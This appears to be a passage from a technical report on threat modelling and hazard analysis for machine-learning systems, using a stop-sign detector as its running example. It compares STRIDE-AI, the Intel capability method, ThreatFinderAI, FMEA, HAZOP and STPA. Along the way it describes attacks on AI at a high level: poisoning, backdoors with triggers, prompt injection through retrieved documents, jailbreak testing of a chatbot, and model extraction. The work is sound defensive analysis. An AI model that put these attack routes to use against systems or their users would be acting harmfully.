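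A carmaker can't prevent extraction by limiting queries, because every car contains the weights. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) ranks attackers by access, from people who can only send remote requests up to people who physically hold the hardware, as anyone who buys the car does. Extraction breaks the confidentiality of the weights (A-11) and causes no hazard by itself, but it makes evasion easier to prepare. The low success rate in the tests on commercial cars applies to attackers who had no copy of the car's model. But even a perfect copy would not guarantee success. Wang and colleagues calculated that some published attacks, designed with full access to the model, would succeed no more than 6.6% of the time against a car that remembers signs.

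*Inference about training data* also starts with queries to a finished model. The attacker may want to know whether a certain record was in the training set, reconstruct part of it, or learn something about the set as a whole. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered names, addresses, credit-card details and access keys from training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that encrypting the data during training doesn't prevent such leaks, because the finished model can still reveal the data.

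For the stop-sign detector, the asset is the road photographs (A-4), which may show faces and number plates. The result would be a loss of privacy and possibly a breach of contract with the photo supplier, but no danger at the junction. The same attack could matter much more in a clinic, because a person's presence in the training set may reveal an illness.

### Threats against the detector's assets

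The table below applies these attacks to the detector. H-1 is still the car entering a junction without stopping at its stop sign. H-2, which is new, is the car braking hard where no sign or obstacle requires it. C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Threat | Asset | Stage | What the attacker must be able to do | Breaks | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-1: stickers hide a stop sign | A-1 | use | reach the sign | I | H-1 |
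| T-2: the car detects a fake stop sign | A-1 | use | put up a poster near the road | I | H-2 |
| T-3: poisoned photographs or labels | A-4, A-5 | collection, labelling | change part of the training set | I, A | H-1, H-2 |
| T-4: backdoor with a visible trigger | A-4, A-5, A-7, then A-1 | training, then use | change training data or code, then show the trigger to the camera | I | H-1, H-2 |
| T-5: tampered base network | A-2, A-3 | pre-training, delivery | reach the supplier's data or files | I | H-1, H-2 |
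| T-6: flood of false detections slows the car's response | A-1, A-13 | use | alter the camera image | A | H-1 |
| T-7: copied detector | A-11, A-14 | use | query the detector or take a car apart | C | none directly; makes T-1 and T-2 easier |
| T-8: recovery of training photographs | A-4 | use | query the detector or hold its weights | C | none; loss of privacy |
| T-9: prompt injection, if a vision-language model makes decisions | A-1 | use | put readable text in view | I, A, C | H-1, H-2 |

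T-6 is easy to rate wrongly. Gu, Gao and colleagues stress in their survey of latency attacks that the same slowdown can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another, depending on how much time the system has to spare and what it does with a late result. The team therefore can't fill in the hazard column without knowing both of these things about the car.

### The catalogues

Analysts usually start from a published catalogue of threats. The catalogues overlap heavily and differ mainly in how they are organised and how much of their content comes from real attacks.

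The latest edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, was published in March 2025. It separates predictive from generative AI and sorts attacks by the property they break, with a separate heading for supply-chain attacks. It doesn't cover conventional attacks on the computers that run a model or failures that happen without an attacker, and it doesn't recommend how much risk to accept. Anyone copying its attack identifiers should check for corrections, because in June 2025 NIST flagged an error on the page where the index begins.

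Most of the taxonomy is based on research papers, but it also describes some real evasion attacks. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Researchers also examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had been unsure about and found 100 that were adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. A team that plans only for sophisticated attacks, such as stickers designed to make a model misread a sign, could overlook simpler ones, such as covering the sign.

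ATLAS, a matrix from the US non-profit MITRE, follows the course of an attack. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that stage, and lists techniques for achieving it. Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. ATLAS adds two, one for gaining access to a model and one for preparing an attack on it. The May 2026 release had 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders. EC-Council, which certifies security staff, gives 170 techniques because it includes sub-techniques.

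These counts go out of date quickly. The September 2025 release had only 66 techniques and 33 case studies, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Much of the growth concerns language models and software agents, so it adds little for a sign detector. ATLAS also has gaps. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* lists threats that its researchers could not find there, including leaks of memorised training data.

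Sources disagree about whether all the ATLAS case studies describe real attacks. CyberDefenders says they are all real attacks on real systems. Vassilev and colleagues write that several, including attacks on malware detectors, were demonstrations by researchers that led to no attacks in the wild. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity for a technique: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Analysts can filter ATLAS by these levels, so it is the most useful of the catalogues for separating observed attacks from laboratory work.

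OWASP, a volunteer organisation for software security, maintains several lists of threats. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10, a 2023 draft, covers most of the attacks on the sign detector. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers language models, and the 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first. Top-ten lists are good for getting a busy team's attention, but they omit everything the contributors ranked lower. The OWASP AI Exchange covers much more. It groups threats by whether they arise through use of the model, during development or from conventional attacks on the running system, and lists safeguards for them. All three depend mainly on expert judgement.

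ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* in 2020 and *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* in 2021. The 2020 report uses the same six asset categories as Mauri and Damiani and includes accidental damage and outages, so it is a good starting point for a team that wants one list for safety and security. The 2021 report covers fewer threats and adds 37 safeguards. Both draw mostly on published literature and are too old to cover prompt injection.

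In 2020 the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a US research group, published a list of 78 risks, organised by the parts of a generic ML system, from raw data to outputs. The institute identified the risks by analysing that design, so the list can include weaknesses that no one has exploited. It also includes problems that need no attacker, such as overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely to handle new ones. A companion list from 2024 covers large language models.

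Observed attacks are a minority even when researchers look for them. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public record of harm involving AI), and 55 from research papers. For the sign detector, NIST's taxonomy seems the best place to start, because its properties and attacker capabilities match columns the team already has. The team can then check ATLAS to see which of those attacks someone has carried out.

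## Linking threats to assets: three methods worked through

The earlier table of threats to the detector starts from known attacks and matches each one to the assets it needs. This works for an analyst who knows the literature, but a reviewer can't easily tell whether the analyst overlooked an asset. Three published methods link threats to assets more systematically. In STRIDE-AI, by Mauri and Damiani, the analyst works out how each asset could fail and matches each failure to a type of threat. In the Intel method, by Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, the analyst records what an attacker could do to each asset and compares this with what known attacks require. ThreatFinderAI, a program presented by von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), takes the assets from a diagram and looks up threats to them.

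### STRIDE-AI: from an asset's function to a threat

STRIDE-AI combines FMEA with STRIDE. The people responsible for each group of assets first list what every asset is supposed to do. Their colleagues note where one asset's function depends on another's and identify defects that could stop an asset from doing its job. Security analysts then match these failure modes to threats. Mauri and Damiani supply questions for the early steps, such as what the asset must not do, what could go wrong at its interfaces, and what has gone wrong with it before.

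A security property connects the failure mode to the threat. Each of the six STRIDE threats breaks one property, and Mauri and Damiani redefine the properties for machine learning:

| Property | Meaning for an ML component | Threat that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | the output verifiably came from the model | spoofing |
| Integrity | outsiders cannot change or add to information in the life cycle | tampering |
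| Non-repudiation | nobody can deny that the model produced an output | repudiation |
| Confidentiality | using the model exposes only its input and output | information disclosure |
| Availability | the outputs are useful and clearly better than random noise | denial of service |
| Authorisation | only authorised parties can send inputs and receive outputs | elevation of privilege |

Applied to three of the detector's assets, the chain looks like this:

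| Asset | Function | Failure mode | Property lost | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-5: labels | tell the training process which boxes contain stop signs | someone flips enough labels | integrity | tampering |
| A-8: validation images | show when training should stop | an altered image makes the error seem to rise | integrity | tampering |
| A-13: detections | tell the object database where signs are | the outputs carry almost no information | availability | denial of service |

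The second row shows the benefit of starting with function. Developers often stop training when the error on the validation set rises, because this suggests overfitting. Mauri and Damiani point out that changing even one item may cause a false rise and end training early. An analyst who starts from well-known attacks could easily miss this threat.

Some of the definitions have odd results. A poisoned detector that answers instantly but at random counts as having lost availability, although it never stops running. No roadside camera can satisfy the definition of authorisation, since anyone with a poster can present an input.

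Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality more precisely for training data. They compare a model *F*, trained on the set *f*, with a model *F′*, trained on the same set but with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The set *f* is confidential if, for any choice of *e*, watching *F* in use reveals no more about *e* than watching *F′* does. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test because it answers by finding the closest training example, so it has to contain the whole set.

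The paper also has tables that list the properties and threats for each asset, but they don't always agree with its text. The row for labelled data lists only authenticity and integrity, so an analyst who copied it would miss the recovery of training photographs (T-8), which is what the confidentiality test is about. The analyst would find the tampered base network (T-5) by filing the network under "trained models", but not under "model parameters", where integrity is missing. Live camera images have no row, so the analyst can find the sticker attack (T-1) only through the row for deployed models, which lists all six threats and so doesn't help rule any out. The tables are best used as prompts, with the analyst working out the properties afresh for each asset.

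### The solar-plant case

Mauri and Damiani apply STRIDE-AI to the system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations, and follow two assets in detail. The stream of training data needs authenticity and integrity, so the threats to it are spoofing and tampering. The trained model needs integrity and availability, so its threats are tampering and denial of service. The security expert then asks the developers what would have to happen for each threat to succeed and draws the answers as a threat tree, with the threat at the top and the ways to carry it out below.

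The spoofing tree would look familiar in any distributed system. An attacker poses as the energy company to the outside platform that trains the model, or as the platform to the company. The tampering tree is more specific to machine learning:

- Tampering with the training data stream
  - inject records that did not come from the company, with random or chosen labels
  - flip the labels on records that did come from the company

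The expert deletes the first branch because an attacker can't sign an invented reading without a data logger's key. They keep the second because the signatures don't cover the labels, so an attacker can relabel a genuine reading that preceded a breakdown as "normal" without invalidating its signature.

Deleting the branch seems too confident, because it assumes that the platform checks every signature, the keys stay secret, and something stops an attacker from resending old signed readings. Mauri and Damiani write later that adding new records takes more effort than flipping labels, which is a weaker claim than ruling out added records. A team could keep the branch and write the assumptions next to it, so that someone knows to reopen the question if a key leaks.

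The detector has the same gap. Its photo supplier could sign every photograph, but the labelling contractor adds the boxes and sign types afterwards, so the supplier's signatures wouldn't cover them. The contractor could sign each photograph together with its labels, which would stop anyone else from changing them unnoticed. That wouldn't stop a dishonest employee of the contractor, so the team would still need to check a sample of labels itself.

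For the trained model, the tree describes someone with access to the remote platform making the model run on a CPU instead of a GPU, which doubles the delay, so predictions are out of date when they arrive. Mauri and Damiani classify this as tampering, although a late answer looks more like a loss of availability. Their general definition of availability doesn't mention time, so a team worried about a flood of false detections (T-6) should add a deadline to it.

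This is the only case in the paper, and nobody tested whether a second analyst would draw the same trees.

### Other versions of STRIDE

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same name for a different method, intended for generative AI, and doesn't cite Mauri and Damiani. The method has six phases, from defining the scope to reporting, and includes penetration testing. It gives each STRIDE threat one new meaning instead of analyzing failure modes. For example, tampering becomes poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training. None of the six meanings covers a sticker on a stop sign, though the paper recommends a tool for testing evasion.

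Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on a chatbot that read customer emails. They ran 50 adversarial prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 15% after they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put tags around the email text. This is evidence that the two safeguards helped that chatbot. The test doesn't show whether the method finds more threats than other methods do, because the researchers didn't compare them.

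*ASTRIDE* (2025), which presents another STRIDE variant for AI agents, adds to the naming confusion by attributing "STRIDE-AI" to Zhou and colleagues and listing Mauri and Damiani's work separately as "STRIDE for AI/ML". A safety record that mentions STRIDE-AI should therefore name the method's authors.

Some teams use STRIDE without adapting it. *SecMLOps* does this for a pedestrian detector, which is similar to the sign detector. The researchers rate each of the 16 elements in its data-flow diagram against all six threats, which gives 96 cells. Poisoned images appear under both spoofing and tampering. The text describes a high risk from adversarial examples once the detector is deployed, yet the only high rating for that process is for denial of service. This is probably because ordinary STRIDE has no obvious category for an input that comes from the real camera, arrives unaltered and still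 misleads the model.

### The Intel method: what an attacker can do to an asset

Security analysts usually ask whether an attacker could break an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide the first two into four capabilities each and leave availability whole, which makes nine:

| Capability | Meaning | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | read all of it | copy the full table of validation results |
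| Partially inspect | read some of it | see only the results for wet roads |
| Indirectly inspect | infer its properties from effects | learn about the training photographs by querying the detector |
| Monitor | see whether and how often it is in use | notice each time the team downloads a base network |
| Make arbitrary changes | rewrite any part | replace the released weights |
| Make limited changes | alter part of it, or alter it under constraints | change some of the labels |
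| Influence | affect it indirectly | shift the weights by changing the training data |
| Contribute | add to it without reading the rest | supply some of the photographs |
| Withhold | prevent access to it | delete the field images |

*Contribute* matters most for machine learning. Someone who only contributes photographs to a dataset can poison the detector, but an ordinary access review might not list them because they have no access to the team's systems and can't read the other photographs.

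A strong capability usually includes weaker ones. Anyone who can rewrite an asset freely can also read it, add to it and delete it. Analysts therefore record only the weakest capability that would be enough to carry out an attack.

A capability over part of an asset usually gives a weaker one over the whole, as with the supplier of a tenth of the photographs. Capabilities also tend to weaken as they pass to other assets that depend on the first. If that supplier is dishonest, the chain runs like this:

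supplier's own photographs: make limited changes → whole training set: contribute → detector's weights: influence → detections: influence

The supplier can alter its own photographs, but only in ways that the labelling contractor won't notice. Training derives the detector's weights from all the photographs, so the supplier affects the weights, and therefore what the detector reports, without opening the weights file.

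A "weaker" attacker has less access but may still do serious damage. Backdoors have been planted in language models just by adding 250 malicious documents to the training text. Access also doesn't always shrink at later stages of the pipeline. Someone who alters stored photographs has to keep the changes inconspicuous, but someone who compromises the library that makes altered copies during training (A-6) can change those copies freely because nobody reviews them.

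The rules for weakening also leave room for judgement, so two analysts could reasonably label the same route differently. In one of the paper's examples, arbitrary changes to some of the raw data become limited changes to the dataset, and in another, arbitrary changes to the descriptions of a language model's tools become only a contribution to its prompt.

### Matching capabilities to attacks

The team then compares the recorded capabilities with a set of attack descriptions. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues work through a backdoor attack, which requires the attacker to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the inputs during use. The photo supplier meets the first condition, and anyone who can put a sticker on a stop sign meets the second, so the backdoor with a visible trigger (T-4) belongs on the detector's list.

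Writing the attack down this way also helps the team decide where to stop it. Retraining on cleaner data would address the first condition but could be expensive. The researchers suggest a defender might instead check the model's answer against another sensor, such as lidar.

The team enters its assumptions about suppliers in the same record. For the base network, it lists the supplier's assumed capability as "contribute" for A-2 and assumes the supplier cannot change A-3 directly.

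The algorithm as printed checks each requirement separately against one pooled list of capabilities, without checking that the same attacker has all of them. This makes little difference for T-4, because a photo supplier can also buy a sticker. But an attack that needed one capability held by a car owner and another held by the network supplier's engineer would count as feasible even if the two had no way of working together. The paper does advise separate analyses for different adversaries, and adding a column for who holds each capability would apply that advice to the matching.

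### The document-retrieval case

The Intel researchers' main case study is Enterprise RAG, a system that searches a company's documents and passes relevant extracts to a language model along with the user's question. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the lists for searching. Filters check text before the system builds the prompt and after the language model answers.

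The researchers list the assets and consider a jailbreak, an attack that gets the model to produce output it should refuse. They say the attacker must be able to write specially crafted queries, get past the filter and receive the unfiltered answer. They conclude that the documents and database are well protected, but that clever prompts might get past the filter.

This is a thin demonstration. "Get past the filter" almost restates the attack, so the team learns little from it about how the attack might become possible. The case study also mostly replaces the nine capabilities with "read", "write" and "execute", and "execute" isn't one of the nine. The researchers ran no attacks on the system and didn't compare their list of threats with anyone else's.

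The full method would have suited this system well. An employee who can add one document to the company's files can contribute to the database. If a search retrieves that document, its text becomes part of the language model's input, so the employee can influence answers to other people's questions without typing a query. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe this chain in general terms earlier in the paper but don't work through it for this system.

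They have built software to do the matching but report no measurements of how well it works. They were still building their collection of attack descriptions in 2025, so a team using the method should expect to write many of its own.

### ThreatFinderAI: looking threats up from a diagram

ThreatFinderAI requires less knowledge from its user. The user first names a key asset and the property that matters most, such as the confidentiality of patient data. They then draw the system with a set of 72 shapes, each tagged with the type of asset it represents. The software uses the tags to search for threats in a graph built from ENISA's 2020 report, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS. For a training dataset from an untrusted source, for instance, it could suggest data poisoning. The user keeps the relevant suggestions and can then ask for safeguards.

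Users can find attacks they didn't know about, but only if they draw the assets those attacks affect. Von der Assen and colleagues recommend drawing data collection even when a supplier does it out of the user's sight. For the detector, a user who left out the network supplier's images would get no suggestions about them, and the finished list would not show that anything was missing.

The program highlights threats to the key asset, and filters can shorten the list further. In a second case, involving a law firm, filters reduced six suggested threats to three. But filters can also hide relevant threats. If the detector's team showed only threats to integrity, it would miss the theft of the validation results (A-10), which an attacker could use to decide where to put a sticker.

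### The ThreatFinderAI user test

Von der Assen and colleagues also tested their method with people who hadn't designed it. Four experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. They found 44 threats using industry reports and academic papers. ThreatFinderAI's graph contained 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts found.

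Seven other people then watched a video tutorial and analysed the same platform with ThreatFinderAI. None reported any security knowledge. Two had master's degrees in data science and practical experience of AI, three had studied software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one had a law degree. The experts judged that four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one of the software graduates and the pharmacist.

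That is encouraging, especially the result for the pharmacist, who had struggled to identify assets. But seven people are too few to estimate a success rate. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for four out of seven would run from about 18% to 90%. The researchers conclude that AI knowledge helps, which is plausible, but with groups this small, one different result could have changed the pattern. No group did the task without the tool, so the test also can't show how much the tool helped.

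The scoring also makes success easier, because the graph contains every threat the experts found. A user who drew all the right assets and accepted every suggestion would get full marks, even if the list included as many as 52 threats the experts had not identified. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that users still had to discard less relevant suggestions, but they don't report how many each person kept, or how many relevant threats the other three missed. A complete but long list may be little help to a team that has to write requirements for each threat.

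The experts were also not neutral, because they judged whether other people's work matched a baseline they had written themselves. If all four had overlooked a genuine threat, a participant's result would have been the same whether or not they found it. The researchers accept that they can't prove the baseline is complete, and say no perfect threat model exists to test it against.

Participants also rated the tool's ease of use from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 45 to 85 and averaged 62. One of the two data scientists found all the relevant threats but disliked the diagram editor and gave the tool 55.

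### Later automation and better tests

Later work automates more of the process, but its evidence is no stronger. *OntoSecAI* (Ullah, Haleem and Ullah, 2025) criticises Mauri and Damiani's method as manual and static, and replaces it with 30 rules that software can apply to a description of a system. Many of the rules assume what they are supposed to find. One states, in effect, that if an adversary copies a model, the model is threatened by copying, so an analyst has to suspect the attack before the rule can identify it. ThreatFinderAI, by contrast, needs only the presence of an asset to bring up a threat.

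Ullah and colleagues checked their rules on ten cases from ATLAS, which had also supplied much of the system's knowledge about threats. At least one result looks wrong. For an attack in which researchers copied a machine-translation service, the system lists the vulnerability as an out-of-bounds read, a programming error in which software reads memory it shouldn't. This error has no obvious connection with copying a model.

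Language models could do some of the searching instead. *TRACE* (2026), a method for cloud-based and decentralised organisations, uses them to propose STRIDE threats and check coverage, and treats their output as provisional until a person has reviewed it. The paper warns of generic threat lists and elegant but unrealistic attack trees. It requires every threat to link to a component, data flow, role or connection in the system model, a rule that would also be useful for lists written by people.

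All these methods lack a good test. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which proposes using a language model to analyse applications that contain one, notes that there is no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. A follow-up, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), compares ThreMoLIA with Microsoft's threat-modelling tool on two applications with known vulnerabilities, rather than relying on an expert's list. Both tools are judged against the same vulnerabilities, but neither gets credit for finding a threat that wasn't planted. A similar test for the sign detector might hide flipped labels, an altered training library and a tampered base network in a copy of the pipeline, then see which methods lead analysts to all three.

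### Choosing a method

No study has compared the three methods on the same system, so the choice depends mostly on who will do the analysis and how much of the system they can inspect.

STRIDE-AI suits a team that runs most of its own pipeline and can bring data scientists and security staff together. The data scientists know what each dataset is for and how it tends to fail, and the security staff don't need to know every published attack. The work is slow, and the team should check the paper's tables against its own reasoning.

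ThreatFinderAI is the better choice for a team that has no security specialist and needs a first list of threats quickly. It works best when the system is made of familiar parts that the 72 shapes can represent. The prototype stores its threat catalogues as files, so someone has to keep them up to date. A person with security experience should also review which threats the users kept and discarded.

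If much of the product comes from suppliers whose systems the team can't inspect, the Intel method has the clearest advantage. It is also the most demanding, because the team has to judge capabilities consistently and write attack descriptions. The method's published case study gives little guidance on either.

The stop-sign team should probably choose the Intel method, because suppliers, contractors, outside developers or testers handle at least seven of the team's fifteen assets, including the base network, the photographs and the labels. The team would still benefit from asking STRIDE-AI's questions about function for the assets it controls. If it used only a list of known attacks, it might never consider what happens if one altered validation image stops training early.

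## Finding hazards that need no attacker

The car can run a stop sign even if nobody has put stickers on the sign, poisoned the training data or tampered with the network. Engineers mostly use three procedures to find out how this could happen. With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can fail and trace the effects up to the car. With a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they ask how each flow of data could deviate from what the designers intended. With system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the losses they want to prevent and look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. None of these procedures includes a systematic search for the weather, light and road conditions that a learned detector handles badly, so ISO 21448 requires one.

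### FMEA: from a missed sign to the junction

An FMEA is a table with one row per failure mode. Each row gives the effect on the next part, the effect on the whole product, the likely causes and any existing safeguards. In STRIDE-AI, Mauri and Damiani also reason upward from the parts to the whole product, but to find threats.

A single row for the detector, "the model errs", is too vague to be useful, because the effect depends on what the error is and how long it lasts. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker remembers objects that the detector has already found, and drops one only after nine consecutive missed detections. One missed frame therefore has no effect, but five more misses after the drop, fourteen in total, lead to a crash. The team needs different safeguards for the two cases.

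The hazard from a missed detection also depends on distance. *The missing link* (2021) groups errors into patterns, such as all objects missed within 20 metres of the car, because missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while missing a distant one may be harmless. For stop signs, misses are dangerous at longer range. A car on packed snow can brake at about 3 m/s², so it needs 63 metres to stop from 70 km/h. If the detector can find signs from 80 metres, the car has 17 metres, or just under 0.9 seconds, to detect the sign and start braking. A miss at 70 metres can therefore matter more than a miss at 10 metres, when the car should already be braking.

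A more useful table for the detector might list H-1, in which the car enters a junction without stopping at its stop sign, and H-2, in which the car brakes hard where no sign or obstacle requires it.

| Failure mode | Effect on the car | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| FM-1: misses a sign in one frame | usually none, if the object database already holds the sign | sensor noise, a passing lorry |
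| FM-2: misses a sign throughout the approach | does not stop (H-1) | low sun, a sign design absent from the training data |
| FM-3: finds a sign only close to the junction | brakes too late (H-1) | too few pixels at long range |
| FM-4: reports a stop sign that is not there | brakes without reason (H-2) | a red advertising board |
| FM-5: places a sign too far ahead | stops beyond the line (H-1) | a box drawn too small |
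| FM-6: places a side road's sign on the car's own road | brakes without reason (H-2) | a sign that wind has turned on its post |
| FM-7: labels a stop sign as another type | slows down but does not stop (H-1) | worn paint, wrong training labels |

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) also separates missed objects from mislabelled ones, and notes that designers can always add an "unknown failure mode" to such a list. This is reasonable for software that has to report a fault even when it can't identify which one. In an FMEA, though, the extra row would have no cause or effect to analyse.

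The causes column is the hardest to fill in for a learned component. A typical detector proposes candidate boxes, adjusts their positions, scores each one and discards weak or duplicate candidates. It can lose a sign at any of these stages. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) therefore classifies missed objects by the stage that failed, and warns against assuming that a badly placed box comes from the stage that adjusts positions. The repair depends on which stage failed. Lowering the score threshold can recover a sign that scored just below it, but won't help if the detector never proposed a box there.

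*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) uses an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector, with an extra layer between error and cause. The table links each type of error to an insufficiency, such as poor robustness or poor generalisation, then to its underlying causes, and then to measures that engineers can take during design or operation. The paper also notes that later filters may catch most false positives, in which case designers can tune the detector to miss fewer pedestrians and accept more false alarms. For the stop-sign car, similar tuning would reduce H-1 but increase H-2, so the team would first have to show that its filter works.

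A table organised by component can miss failures that involve several components. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. Their "AI-FMEA" therefore covers four levels: technical components, the operating loop around them, the conduct of AI agents, and networks and governance. The agent level is mostly irrelevant to the stop-sign detector, which takes no actions of its own, but the operating loop is relevant because it includes how the database and decision module use the detections.

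### Correct outputs that are still hazardous

FMEA identifies failures, but a detector can also contribute to a hazard when its output is correct. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a lane-keeping system that accurately measures its distance from lane markings that road workers have tried to remove, so the car follows the wrong lane. Similarly, a stop-sign detector could correctly report a sign left up at roadworks after temporary traffic lights have replaced it. The car would then brake hard at a green light with another car close behind it.

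Smith and colleagues sort hazardous outputs by two questions: whether the output was accurate, and whether developers could have expected it from what they saw in validation. The answers give four "hazard contribution modes":

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | the system follows old lane markings that it has located correctly | sensor and processing errors make a lane boundary seem further away than it is |
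| Unexpected | a drone banks left to avoid an aircraft approaching head-on, a manoeuvre that earned high reward in training, but the rules of the air require both to bank right | a detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The "with error" column covers more than failures. Smith and colleagues distinguish the error that a requirement permits from the error that the system can safely tolerate, and the permitted error may be larger. Suppose a requirement allows the detector to misplace a sign by up to 5 metres, but the crossing lane begins 3 metres beyond the stop line. A 4-metre error meets the requirement but puts the front of the car into crossing traffic. An FMEA that defines failure as breaking a requirement would omit this error.

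The main response to the expected modes is prevention, for example adding images of roadworks to the training and test data. For the unexpected modes, Smith and colleagues rely more on monitoring during use and on backup systems. An analyst can't list an unexpected output in advance, since listing it makes it expected, so the lower row of the table is mainly a reason to budget for monitoring. Smith and colleagues propose using their modes alongside FMEA, and their examples are illustrations rather than results from a deployed system.

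### HAZOP: guide words along the data flow

A HAZOP team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and states what should happen at each node or in each flow between nodes. The team then combines guide words with attributes of the flow, such as its timing or content, to suggest deviations. For each deviation that seems possible, the team looks for causes, consequences and safeguards.

The table applies this to the flow of detections (A-13) from the stop-sign detector to the object database. The intention is that every relevant sign arrives once per frame, with the correct type and position.

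| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no detections arrive | pre-processing rejects every frame in a dark underpass | H-1 |
| more | far more detections arrive than usual | the car passes a depot full of road signs | H-1, if the database discards the sign that matters |
| part of | a sign arrives without its position | a software update changed the message format | H-1 |
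| other than | a stop sign arrives as another type | worn paint | H-1 |
| early | the sign at the next junction arrives before the car has passed this one | a long, straight road | H-2 |
| late | a detection arrives half a second after the camera took the frame | an overheated processor | H-1 |

The hazard in the "more" row has the same effect as the flood of false detections in T-6, but it needs no attacker. The hazard in the "late" row might not appear in an FMEA of the detector, because the detection itself is correct. At 70 km/h the car travels nearly 10 metres in half a second, so if the database doesn't correct for the delay, it will place the sign about 10 metres too far ahead.

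This table covers only the car in use. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) includes development by splitting the analysis into three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning life cycle and the inside of the model. The paper calls deviations on the lower levels "latent hazards", because they can't hurt anyone until they affect the system's behaviour. It also adapts the guide words, so "less", which in a chemical plant can mean too little of an additive, now means less data. New words include "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable", which refers to data that nobody can label.

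At the life-cycle level, "incapable" leads the team to ask what the labelling contractor does with photographs in which leaves cover half the sign. If the contractor skips them, the detector may never learn to recognise such signs. "Less" is useful for pre-processing, which resizes each frame. A sign 75 cm wide and 80 metres away is only about 16 pixels wide in the image from a camera that covers 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels. If pre-processing shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels, the sign is about 5 pixels wide, which may explain FM-3. The team would then ask whether the model's feature-extracting layers can use so few pixels.

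Qi and colleagues tried the method on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" led them to the hazard of an erratic trajectory. They listed missing sensor data as one cause and an acoustic guidance system as one possible safeguard. At the life-cycle level, "wrong label" led to low prediction accuracy.

Some rows add less information. In one, a "wrong" setting leads to an "inappropriate hyperparameter", which only restates the deviation. Another lists loss of communication as a hazard, although Leveson and Thomas would treat it as a cause.

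Linking the levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for a causal link where the same guide word appears on two levels, so "no localisation" might explain "no action". They accept that this fails when analysts choose different words for the same problem. They also sketch a network of probabilities connecting the levels, but its numbers are only illustrative. The stop-sign team would do better to write the links by hand, for example from skipped photographs to "no detections arrive", and from there to H-1.

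The team can stop before the innermost level if safeguards at higher levels handle every hazard the team has found. Qi and colleagues assume that higher-level safeguards are easier to apply. That is probably true for a team that bought its base network and can change the database more easily than the network's layers.

### STPA: from losses to a constraint

STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. The cause may be a broken part, a correct command that comes at the wrong time, or working parts that together produce a dangerous result. The procedure in Leveson and Thomas's handbook has four steps.

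**Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints.** The team names the losses it wants to prevent, which for the car include injury or death (L-1) and damage to vehicles or other property (L-2). It then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. H-1 and H-2 can each lead to both. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, and advise against using the word "unsafe" in them, because the hazards are supposed to define what "unsafe" means.

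Inverting a hazard gives a constraint on the whole system:

- SC-1: the car must stop before entering a junction where a stop sign applies to it [H-1].
- SC-2: if the car enters the junction without stopping, it must detect crossing traffic and take action to avoid a collision [H-1].

Neither constraint mentions a camera or a neural network, which leaves the designers free to use a map of known stop signs as well.

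**Step 2: the control structure.** The team draws who or what gives commands, what they control, and what feedback comes back:

commands: decision module → brakes → movement of the car

feedback: road and sign → camera → pre-processing → stop-sign detector → object database → decision module

commands: development team → released weights → stop-sign detector

feedback: car → field images → development team

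A controller's process model is its internal record of the situation. The decision module's process model includes the signs in the object database. In this drawing, the detector supplies only feedback, not commands, so its errors enter the analysis in step 4 as causes of a bad command.

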